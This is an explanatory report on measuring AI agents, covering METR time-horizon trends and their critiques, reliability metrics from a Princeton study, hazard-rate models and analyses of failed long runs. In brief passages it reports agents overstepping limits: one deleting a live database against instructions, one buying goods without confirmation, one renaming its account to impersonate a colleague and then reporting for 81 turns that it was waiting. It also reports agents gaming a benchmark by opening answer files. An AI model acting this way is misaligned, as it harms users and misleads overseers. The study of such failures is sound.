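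Most of METR's alternatives lower the horizon, but other corrections would raise it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR's method ignores people who failed. If one programmer finishes a task in four hours and two others give up, it counts as a four-hour task, though a typical programmer would need longer. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler also estimates that if the people METR timed were all faster or slower than is typical, by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

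### Why the doubling time is more certain

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. This is because if METR's programmers all take twice as long as they should, every horizon on the chart is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same.

The forecasts depend much more on the rate of growth than on today's horizon. An error of 2.3 times in the horizon is about 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, correcting it would move a forecast by a little over four months. The effect of an error in the rate grows with each doubling, which is why the slower and faster rates give dates years apart for when agents will be able to do a year's work.

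An error that grew with task length would affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for one. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger programmers, who finished them sooner than a typical professional would. If so, the longest tasks would take a typical professional longer than measured, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. METR suspects that the lengths of some of its longest tasks are exaggerated, which would have the opposite effect. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data that could settle the question.

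The choice of tasks also affects the results more than the choice of analysis does. When METR changed its task suite, GPT-4's estimated horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. METR thinks the new suite is better, but acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing tasks and that the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the originals. There is good evidence that horizons on tasks like these have been doubling in well under a year, but much weaker evidence on whether the doubling time since 2024 is three months or four.

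### Whether each doubling is the same amount of progress

The trend argument treats every doubling of task length as equivalent. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks in the suite is for AI, then comparing that difficulty with the time people took. Over most of the range, tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, as METR assumes. But difficulty hardly changes among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes.

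A small improvement can therefore take a model through this range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, are the most affected, and some of Nguyen and Fithian's revised figures for them fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predict results better than METR's do on tasks left out of the fitting. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincide.

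This did not spoil the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a score for each model's ability that does not depend on converting difficulty into minutes. Plotted on a suitable scale, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. So METR's chart seems to show quite accurately how good models are at METR's tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay regular for longer tasks. If tasks of 50 to 500 hours were about equally hard for AI, horizons could rise sharply while the agents barely improved. Horizons could also stall while the agents kept improving, if difficulty rose steeply after 50 hours. METR's new suite extends into this range, so it needs the same test. Forecasts that use horizons of a year, or Lifland's 125 years, go far beyond any task anyone has timed.

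Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks the problem affects every measure of AI progress. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall require a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for capability. A benchmark measures something related to capability, but a small rise in the score could reflect a very large improvement in what matters, or the reverse. For example, going from never making scientific breakthroughs to occasionally making them might change everything, while going from occasional to usual success would matter much less. Lewis accepts that scores can still put models roughly in order.

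METR measures task length in human time, which has a regular unit, since two hours is exactly twice one hour. But its measurements cannot show that twice the hours means twice the capability, and METR itself calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian's ability score also has a regular unit, because each extra point multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. Those tasks are all METR's, though, and someone who cares about other tasks, or cares more about rare successes than common ones, has no reason to accept the score as a measure of capability in general.

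Lewis's objection is strongest against claims about acceleration, because whether progress has sped up can depend on whether one counts hours, doublings or benchmark points, and the data don't show which measure is right. The objection matters less for practical questions. An employer can use a time horizon to help judge whether an agent can handle a job that takes a contractor a day, without any theory of how capability adds up. The AI Futures Project's method also requires less than Lewis demands, since it assumes only that some particular horizon will be enough for full coding automation. However, its members' estimates of that horizon differ by a factor of 125.

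### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations and rarely involve other people. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes this to the need to mark results automatically, which favors well-defined tasks over the messy ones common in everyday work. Naam compares the benchmark trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of agents. The length of task at which agents succeeded 80% of the time was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark trend implied 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's figure. The gap also appeared to be growing.

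Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a general index of benchmark scores, and METR never measured it. METR's own figure of 27 hours is a different measure, a 50% horizon. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the same is true of the newest models, METR's results imply an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours, 13 or 14 times OpenAI's figure. Comparing the same models on both sides, Naam's method gives a gap of 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Real requests also include some that nobody could fulfill, an objection Naam discusses, while METR's suite contains few or none. The true gap is probably well below 133 times, but nothing here suggests that it is small.

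METR largely agrees with the direction of this criticism. It says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, that agents did worse on the messier tasks even in its first study, and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. But METR argues that the growth trend may still hold for tasks with different horizons, because it found similar exponential growth in other fields that started from different horizons.

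That defense works only where the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI, as it is in software. When METR tried tasks about understanding videos, it found little connection between the time people took and whether models succeeded. Mertens and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, found only a weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, an agent can fail at a five-minute task and succeed at a five-hour one, so no single length of time describes what it can do. The horizon might still double every few months, but knowing its length would not help anybody predict which tasks the agent could take over.

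Using a 50% success rate also makes the chart look more impressive than it would at the reliability most work requires. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. It expects a similar trend at higher success rates, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar speeds, but the horizons at higher rates start much lower and so remain much shorter. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it mostly reflects the curve's shape and its poor fit on easy tasks. It does show that a 12-hour horizon at 50% success guarantees little to a user who needs an agent to succeed nearly every time.

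## How dependable agents are when a task is repeated or varied

A time horizon is an average over many different tasks. Someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every morning also wants to know whether an agent that managed it yesterday will manage it today. Testers measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate runs of a task. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of the runs succeeds, so it measures capability.)

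Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on this measure. An agent that averages 90% passes eight runs in a row only 43% of the time if each run of every task has an independent 90% chance of success (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). If it always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the tenth, it passes all eight runs 90% of the time.

In METR's repeated runs, agents tended to fail the same tasks each time, and all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. But requiring repeated success still shortens the tasks an agent can handle. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of passing four runs in a row. That length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If every run on tasks of the same length had the same independent chance of success,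 METR's curve would make it about 5 times shorter with a *β* of 1 and 16 times shorter with a *β* of 0.6. If agents either always or never completed each task, it would be no shorter.

A small test of a newer model shows a similar pattern. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks. It passed 58 of the 63 runs (92%) and completed 20 of the tasks at least once. Three of the five failures were on the task it never completed, and the other two were on one or two other tasks. The agent therefore passed all three runs on 18 or 19 tasks (86% or 90%). If every run had an independent 92% chance of passing, the expected figure would be 78%.

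Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* counts an office task as solved only if an agent succeeds in all five runs. By that standard, Claude Fable 5 solved 57.8% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.1%, and the GPT-5.5 models solved about 46–48%. Toloka, which designed the benchmark and has a commercial interest in testing, concludes that capability was never the bottleneck. But these figures alone can't support that conclusion, because a task that an agent never solves lowers its score as much as one it solves only sometimes.

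### The Princeton study

Agents in real use also face customers who word the same request differently, services that go down and databases that change their formats. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents under these conditions in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, extends their earlier results to 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026.

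Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, open files and combine several pieces of information. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

Each agent did every task five times. It also did the tasks with reworded instructions, with faults in its tools and with data in altered formats. Afterward, it rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, and a separate language model searched the record for broken rules. The twelve metrics fall under four dimensions:

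| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Tool faults, altered formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

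The score for consistent outcomes is the average, over all tasks, of:

(2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do, so an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On GAIA, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent solved 12.9% of tasks and the most accurate solved 79.2%, but both scored 0.84 for consistent outcomes. That score means that between 17% and 25% of tasks had mixed results.

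For robustness, the researchers divide the agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. For predictability they use the Brier score:

1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe.

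### How much dependability has improved

causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* gives yearly rates for GAIA, based on the study's earlier version with 14 models. Accuracy rose by about 0.21 a year and dependability by about 0.03, a sevenfold difference.

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because dependability had much less room to rise. On the current GAIA scores, the share of failed tasks falls by about three-quarters, from 87% for the least accurate agent to 21% for the most accurate. Dependability scores range from 0.69 to 0.85, so the distance from a perfect score falls by about half. Measured this way, accuracy still varies more than dependability, but by a factor far smaller than seven.

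The earlier version also had a mistake in its formula for consistent outcomes, which gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. Its published scores ranged from 30% to 75%. The corrected scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website range from 55% to 87%, though the set of models also changed. The researchers closed several loopholes in GAIA too. Agents had been able to open a file that contained the answers, and many had gone straight to websites that published them.

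The correction did not change the researchers' conclusion. The newer models are much more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more dependable on GAIA than the models before them. Dependability improved somewhat on τ-bench, where an agent has fewer possible actions. In late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker dated from April and May, so it had no results for GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models. Toloka's figures suggest Fable 5 passes repeated runs more often than its predecessors, but they don't cover reworded requests or how well the agent predicts its own failures.

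### The weakest points

Rabanser and colleagues found that predictability was the weakest dimension. Agents have become better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their average success rate. But an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

Discrimination is an agent's ability to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent with the highest accuracy on the tracker, 80.0%, had a discrimination score of 0.54. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a score of 0.567 for GPT-5.2.

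An agent that handles the easy cases and passes the hard ones to a person needs confidence scores that distinguish the two. For most models on τ-bench, sending a person the lowest-confidence cases would work no better than choosing cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did somewhat better. On GAIA, more models could distinguish easy cases from hard ones to some extent, but discrimination on that benchmark has mostly stagnated or worsened in newer models.

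Consistency has also improved little. Agents tend to use the same types of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to do a task and so vary more between runs.

Agents did best on robustness, except when the researchers reworded the instructions to imitate ordinary typing, with abbreviations, missing words and small errors. The agent with the highest overall score on GAIA solved 68.5% of tasks as originally worded, but its robustness score of 0.77 implies about 53% after rewording. On τ-bench, rewording lowered most leading models' scores only slightly. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few possible actions, whereas an agent searching the web can spend many steps looking for the wrong thing.

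The nearly perfect scores for coping with tool faults are less impressive than they look. The test software introduces a fault in 20% of calls but, according to the published code, then retries the call itself up to three times. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent encounters a fault in only about 2% of its calls. This is a mild test of how it would handle an outage lasting several hours.

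### Whether the average is fair

The equal weights in the overall score are a choice, and the tracker publishes enough detail to try others. Its five most accurate agents succeed in 77% of tasks on average and its five least accurate in 33%. The table compares their dependability under four ways of combining the metrics:

| Way of combining the metrics | Five least accurate agents | Five most accurate agents | Difference |
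|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as published | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Consistency and predictability only | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Each agent's weakest dimension only | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Consistent outcomes, discrimination and reworded instructions | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

Every version shows a smaller difference than the 44-point difference in accuracy, so the general finding does not depend on using equal weights. But the size of the difference varies with the weights, and the largest is about three times the smallest.

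Predictability accounts for about 70% of the difference in the published score, and much of that may reflect higher accuracy. An agent that reports 90% confidence in everything would have a Brier score of 0.45 if it succeeded in 33% of tasks and 0.80 if it succeeded in 77%, even though it would be no better at predicting when it fails. The real agents' Brier scores rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but their discrimination, which does not rise automatically with accuracy, rose only from 0.60 to 0.67. The published average therefore probably makes the more accurate agents look more dependable than they are.

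The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and neither was a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex. A scaffold that checked the agent's work could change the results considerably. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words, so agents may vary more in ordinary use than in the tests.

### How failure builds up during a task

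Repeating a task shows how often an agent fails, but not at what point. The hazard is the chance that the agent fails at the next moment, given that it hasn't failed so far. If the hazard rises as a task goes on, very long tasks will be especially difficult. If it falls, an agent that gets through the early stages has a good chance of finishing.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, a constant hazard for every minute that the task would take a person. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is then:

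*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. An agent with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of ten-hour tasks, 25% of twenty-hour tasks and 12.5% of thirty-hour tasks. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive element. As Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explains, one reason to expect this is that a task may be a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. An agent that has already completed five hours of work would be no more or less likely to fail in the next hour than it was at the start.

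Ord's model fitted METR's original data well, but in February 2026 he withdrew the claim of constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve called a Weibull distribution:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant when *k* is 1, falls during the task when *k* is below 1, and rises when *k* is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

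The differences are large for long tasks. An agent with constant hazard would succeed about 0.1% of the time on a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon. An agent with a *k* of 0.6 would succeed about 6% of the time, and a person with the same horizon and a *k* of 0.37 about 20%. On very short tasks the order reverses, and the person would fail most often. Hamilton also found that *k* had changed little as models improved. Their horizons had grown mainly because the hazard had fallen by the same proportion throughout the task.

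### Why the curve cannot settle the question

A curve of success rate against task length, drawn from many different tasks, can misrepresent what happens within any one of them. Suppose an agent's hazard is constant in every task, but half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent succeeds on about 73% of one-hour tasks, 37% of seven-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If we read these figures as the progress of a single task, the agent seems to have a 27% chance of failing in the first hour but only a 5% chance of failing in the eighth if it gets that far. The hazard appears to fall because nearly all the agent's successes on long tasks come from the easy ones.

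Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In November 2026 Zhao proved that any curve of METR's type with a *β* of 1 or less could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards that differ from one task to another. It could also come from tasks whose hazards rise. If Hamilton's fitted *k* is 0.6, the true *k* within tasks could be 0.6 or anything higher. Measuring the same curve more precisely would not help determine which.

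Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. If each task has its own constant hazard, doing a task four times carries the same risk as doing one equally difficult task that is four times as long. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of passing four runs in a row should then be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Merlet Echavarría found that it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 or 2.4. That fits a hazard that rises during the task, which would make a task four times as long more than four times as risky. Ord concluded the opposite from Hamilton's curves.

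The evidence for rising hazards is fragile, though. In Zhao's analysis of METR's first task suite, the five strongest models all showed signs of a rising hazard. On Time Horizon 1.1, none of the ten strongest clearly did when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people on. The interpretation also depends on the first steps of a long task being no harder than the same steps would be in a short one.

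Zhao tested that assumption with chains of arithmetic, in which each answer is needed for the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs (87%). When the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them right in 573 of 800 runs (72%). For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 to 96 steps reduced success on the first 48 by about 32 percentage points. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although for Qwen they added only 144 tokens.

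An agent may therefore do worse on long tasks because their length makes every part harder, rather than because it becomes more likely to fail as it goes along. METR records only whether a run succeeded, and Zhao shows that this is usually not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Testers could distinguish them by also checking whether the work is still correct at fixed points during each run.

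The arithmetic is much simpler than an agent's usual work, and neither model is among the best. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct answer to step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. Splitting a long project into parts may therefore help most where somebody can verify each part before the next begins.

### How long a task an agent can do almost every time

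The shape of the curve has a large effect on forecasts of when agents will be able to work unsupervised. METR reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. The table shows what a 27-hour horizon would imply at higher success rates under constant hazard and under METR's own type of curve, the log-logistic, with two different slopes:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, *β* = 1 | Log-logistic, *β* = 0.6 |
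|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 h | 27 h | 27 h |
| 80% | 8 h 41 min | 6 h 45 min | 2 h 41 min |
| 90% | 4 h 6 min | 3 h | 42 min |
| 99% | 23 min | 16 min | 46 s |
| 99.9% | 2 min 20 s | 1 min 37 s | 1 s |

For the 99% row, constant hazard gives 27 hours × log₂(1/0.99), or 1,620 minutes × 0.0145, which is about 23 minutes. The log-logistic curve gives 1,620 minutes ÷ 99^(1/*β*), which is about 16 minutes when *β* is 1 and less than a minute when *β* is 0.6, roughly the slope for Claude Opus 4.6.

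A *β* of 1 also has a natural interpretation without hazard. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats an agent and a task like two chess players with ratings. The task's length determines its rating, and the agent's chance of completing the task depends on how the two ratings compare. This model explains METR's data about as well as constant hazard does, without assuming anything about when an agent fails.

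At METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, going from 46 seconds to 23 minutes would take about 18 months. If each curve kept its shape, agents would succeed on 99% of eight-hour tasks in about 16 months under constant hazard, but only after almost three years with a *β* of 0.6. Both estimates are for 99% success, which is below the 99.9% that Rabanser and colleagues want for high-stakes work.

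We can't tell from existing data which column is right. Ord reports that, on the data Hamilton used, the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve did, although the log-logistic fitted slightly better overall. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time, a tester would need to see about 300 runs without a failure, and for 99.9% about 3,000. The runs would also have to cover the range of tasks the agent will get in use, or the result would apply only to the tests.

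### Where errors enter long runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. They looked for the earliest error that led to the failure, the point where the failure became visible, and any evidence in between that could have alerted the agents.

The original error usually came early, 18% of the way through the median run, and the failure became visible much later. Most errors were bad decisions or invented facts about the task. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged some kind of problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error.

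Wang and colleagues describe one such run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then sent its question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns of the run, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. A person would probably have looked up the right Alex Turner within a minute or two.

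Early errors might suggest that hazard falls during a task, but there are other possible explanations. With a constant hazard, the first error in failed runs would typically come near the middle, unless the agents had almost no chance of success. However, Wang and colleagues deliberately recorded the earliest error that mattered, and failures can make runs longer. The 81 turns of waiting made the original mistake appear much closer to the start than it would have in a run that stopped promptly. Wang and colleagues also studied only failures, so their results don't show how often agents make similar early errors and recover.

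Another reason for caution is that Claude did the reading and classification. Wang and colleagues checked its judgments against human labels for 88 of the runs. The labels marked the step at which a correction would have prevented the failure, and Claude placed the original error before that step in 37 of the 88 runs. Both can be right, because a team may have several chances to correct a mistake before it becomes decisive.

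Returning the agents to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the agents had followed a faulty plan or rule and would have followed it again. According to the analysis, scaffolds could have addressed more of the failures with an independent checker that read the ignored evidence, a precise statement of the task fixed at the start, or regular checks of the agents' beliefs against the actual files and services. Nobody reran the failed tasks with these safeguards, so it is unknown how many failures they would have prevented.

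Some failures came from the scaffold. In one system, 26 of 58 runs ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating model, and the scaffold then produced a final answer that none of the agents had written. A benchmark that recorded only the final answer would have counted these as the agents' mistakes.

### How severe the failures have been

The harm from agents' failures has ranged from trivial to serious. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it not to. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31 without asking its user to confirm the purchase. Rabanser and colleagues also discuss two earlier chatbots that could only give advice. New York City's chatbot told businesses they could do things that were illegal. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a discount for a family funeral after traveling. The airline refused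 the claim, and a tribunal made it pay damages.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have revealed each weakness before release. That is plausible for an agent that buys things without permission, but it is easier to choose the right test after an accident than before one. The cases also don't show how common such failures are, because there is no count of the tasks that the same products completed safely.

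The Princeton tests give a rough idea of how often agents break rules under controlled conditions. The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common problem. GPT-5.2 followed the rules in 94.9% of τ-bench tasks, and its violations had an average severity of 0.625, where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. The safety score is 1 minus the share of tasks with violations times their average severity, so GPT-5.2 scored 1 − 0.051 × 0.625, or about 0.97. Even with this score, an agent handling 1,000 airline requests a day would break rules in about 50 of them, assuming that real customers resembled those in the 26 test tasks.

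Average performance may not be enough for financial firms. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate that would state how independently an agent may act, in what setting, with which powers and under what controls. An agent that failed any minimum safety requirement could not get the certificate, however well it performed on average. A new model, an extra tool or wider access could invalidate the certificate, so the firm might have to retest the agent after every upgrade.

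## Whether success on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work

Nearly all the measurements of task length and reliability come from checkable tasks, but most jobs also include open-ended ones, sometimes with a goal that nobody has fully specified. An agent that passes the same test every time could still be of little use to a manager who can't describe a good result in advance. The owner of the online shop, for example, can test whether a product page loads but not whether it makes a good impression on customers. If agents improve only at work that a program can check, their gains are weak evidence of progress toward general intelligence.

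### Why the gains might not carry over

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a score for each. Tests can score eight attempts at a software repair within minutes. A research group that chooses a new direction may wait a year to find out whether it chose well, and that single result may be luck. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A company can have a second model grade plans or essays against a list of criteria, but the model in training then learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even when the grader is wrong.

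Progress is not guaranteed to be fast even on tasks that are easy to mark. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on several measures and found none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that setup, though it also had little early data for detecting a change. If the suggestion is right, agents improve at the tasks companies train them on, which are mostly tasks a program can mark.

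Benchmarks also favor tasks whose results are easy to check. XLANG Lab and its collaborators tried to avoid this with *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, but they still had to score the results. Where they could not set limits on what counted as a correct result, they tightened the instruction or removed the task. This was sensible, since good work might otherwise have lost marks. But if a shop owner asked for "a better page for new products", a benchmark designer would have to drop the request or turn it into something like "show 'No reviews yet' when a product has no reviews". By rewriting the request, the designer would do part of the agent's job, which is to work out what the owner needs.

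One reason to expect gains on checkable tasks to carry over to open-ended work is that long checkable tasks involve many decisions that no program checks directly, such as which of forty files to open first or when to abandon an approach. Training on the final result reinforces the kinds of decisions that tend to lead to success, and some of these should help in any long piece of work. How much the gains carry over still has to be tested.

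### Research tasks that people delegate to agents

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence on real work. Its staff give agents research tasks every day, and nobody designs those tasks to be easy to mark. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the company's November estimates of how often agents finished such tasks with no human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
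|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. This is a large improvement, and the tasks were work that people actually wanted done.

OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks changed over the same months, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. The effect could be large, because success varies by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. An agent that did only these two kinds of task, and never improved at either, would succeed 30% of the time if monitoring made up a tenth of its work and 52% if monitoring made up half.

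Tasks of a given length could also have become harder, in which case the published rates would understate how much the agents had improved. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level work than before.

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would have needed for a task and whether the agent succeeded. In the September report, OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Those sessions probably include much of the most open-ended work, because a mediocre research plan doesn't produce an error message the way a failed program usually does. If the November figures also leave out such sessions, they show progress on real work, but mostly on work where success is fairly easy to recognize.

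Agents have a low success rate at writing inference and serving code. They are much more successful at monitoring training runs, even though that requires some interpretation. So whether a task involves writing code is not a reliable guide to whether agents can do it.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment and the amount of "AI slop" the agents produced. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are impressions from employees of a company that sells agents, but they include criticism that the company had no commercial reason to publish.

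### How far real work falls short of the benchmarks

The very large gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work depends on a conversion. Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizon expected on METR's tasks, then divides that by the length of task that agents complete inside a company. Both lengths are for an 80% success rate. For the best models in September 2026, the ratio is 133 using OpenAI's task length of 12 minutes and 177 using Google's of 9 minutes.

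When both sides of the comparison use the same models, the ratios of 33 and 41 imply benchmark horizons of six to seven hours for the models that the two companies' staff were using. Using the same models therefore removes about three-quarters of the headline ratio, which compares the best model anywhere with the agents inside one company. Naam also compares the companies' figures with the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario and gets ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

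The first of three objections Naam discusses is that the Epoch Capabilities Index might be the wrong measure. Converting it into hours adds another source of error. But METR's own measurements also imply a 13- or 14-fold gap at OpenAI, so the conversion can't explain the whole gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic, which has released much less data of this kind, may be far ahead. That could help explain why the ratio is 133 for the best model and 33 for OpenAI's, but it can't explain the remaining 33.

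The objection that some requests are impossible is more serious. Suppose 10% of the requests from OpenAI's researchers were impossible. An agent would then have to succeed at 89% of the possible requests to succeed at 80% of all requests. On a curve like METR's with a *β* of 0.66, the agent's 80% horizon on possible tasks would be about 34 minutes instead of 12, and the ratio of 33 would fall to about 12. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. A high success rate is therefore a poor threshold for comparing tidy tasks with messy ones.

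OpenAI's two bands allow a comparison at 50% instead. Suppose the typical task takes a person three hours in one band and six hours in the other. The type of curve METR uses then fits October's success rates with a *β* of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes, reasonably close to OpenAI's 12. METR's highest published figure for a public model is 27 hours, about 11 times as long as the 50% horizon from this fit. If 10% of the requests were impossible, that ratio would fall to about eight.

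Part of the remaining gap may come from how the two organizations estimate human time. METR times people who have never seen the project. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, OpenAI would assign the same task a shorter time than METR would. If newcomers take three times as long as insiders, an eightfold gap shrinks to less than threefold. Nobody has published the data needed to make this correction properly. Naam is right that benchmark horizons exaggerate what agents do at work, but "133 times" is a bad estimate of how much.

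### Judging what is worth doing

The gap often appears within a single model. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

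METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1, but only on "verifiable tasks", and again thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could edit that summary before METR approved it, and METR made its observations in September, before it saw much more of the company's internal information. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) similarly concluded from early results on a different test that AI could not yet do so.

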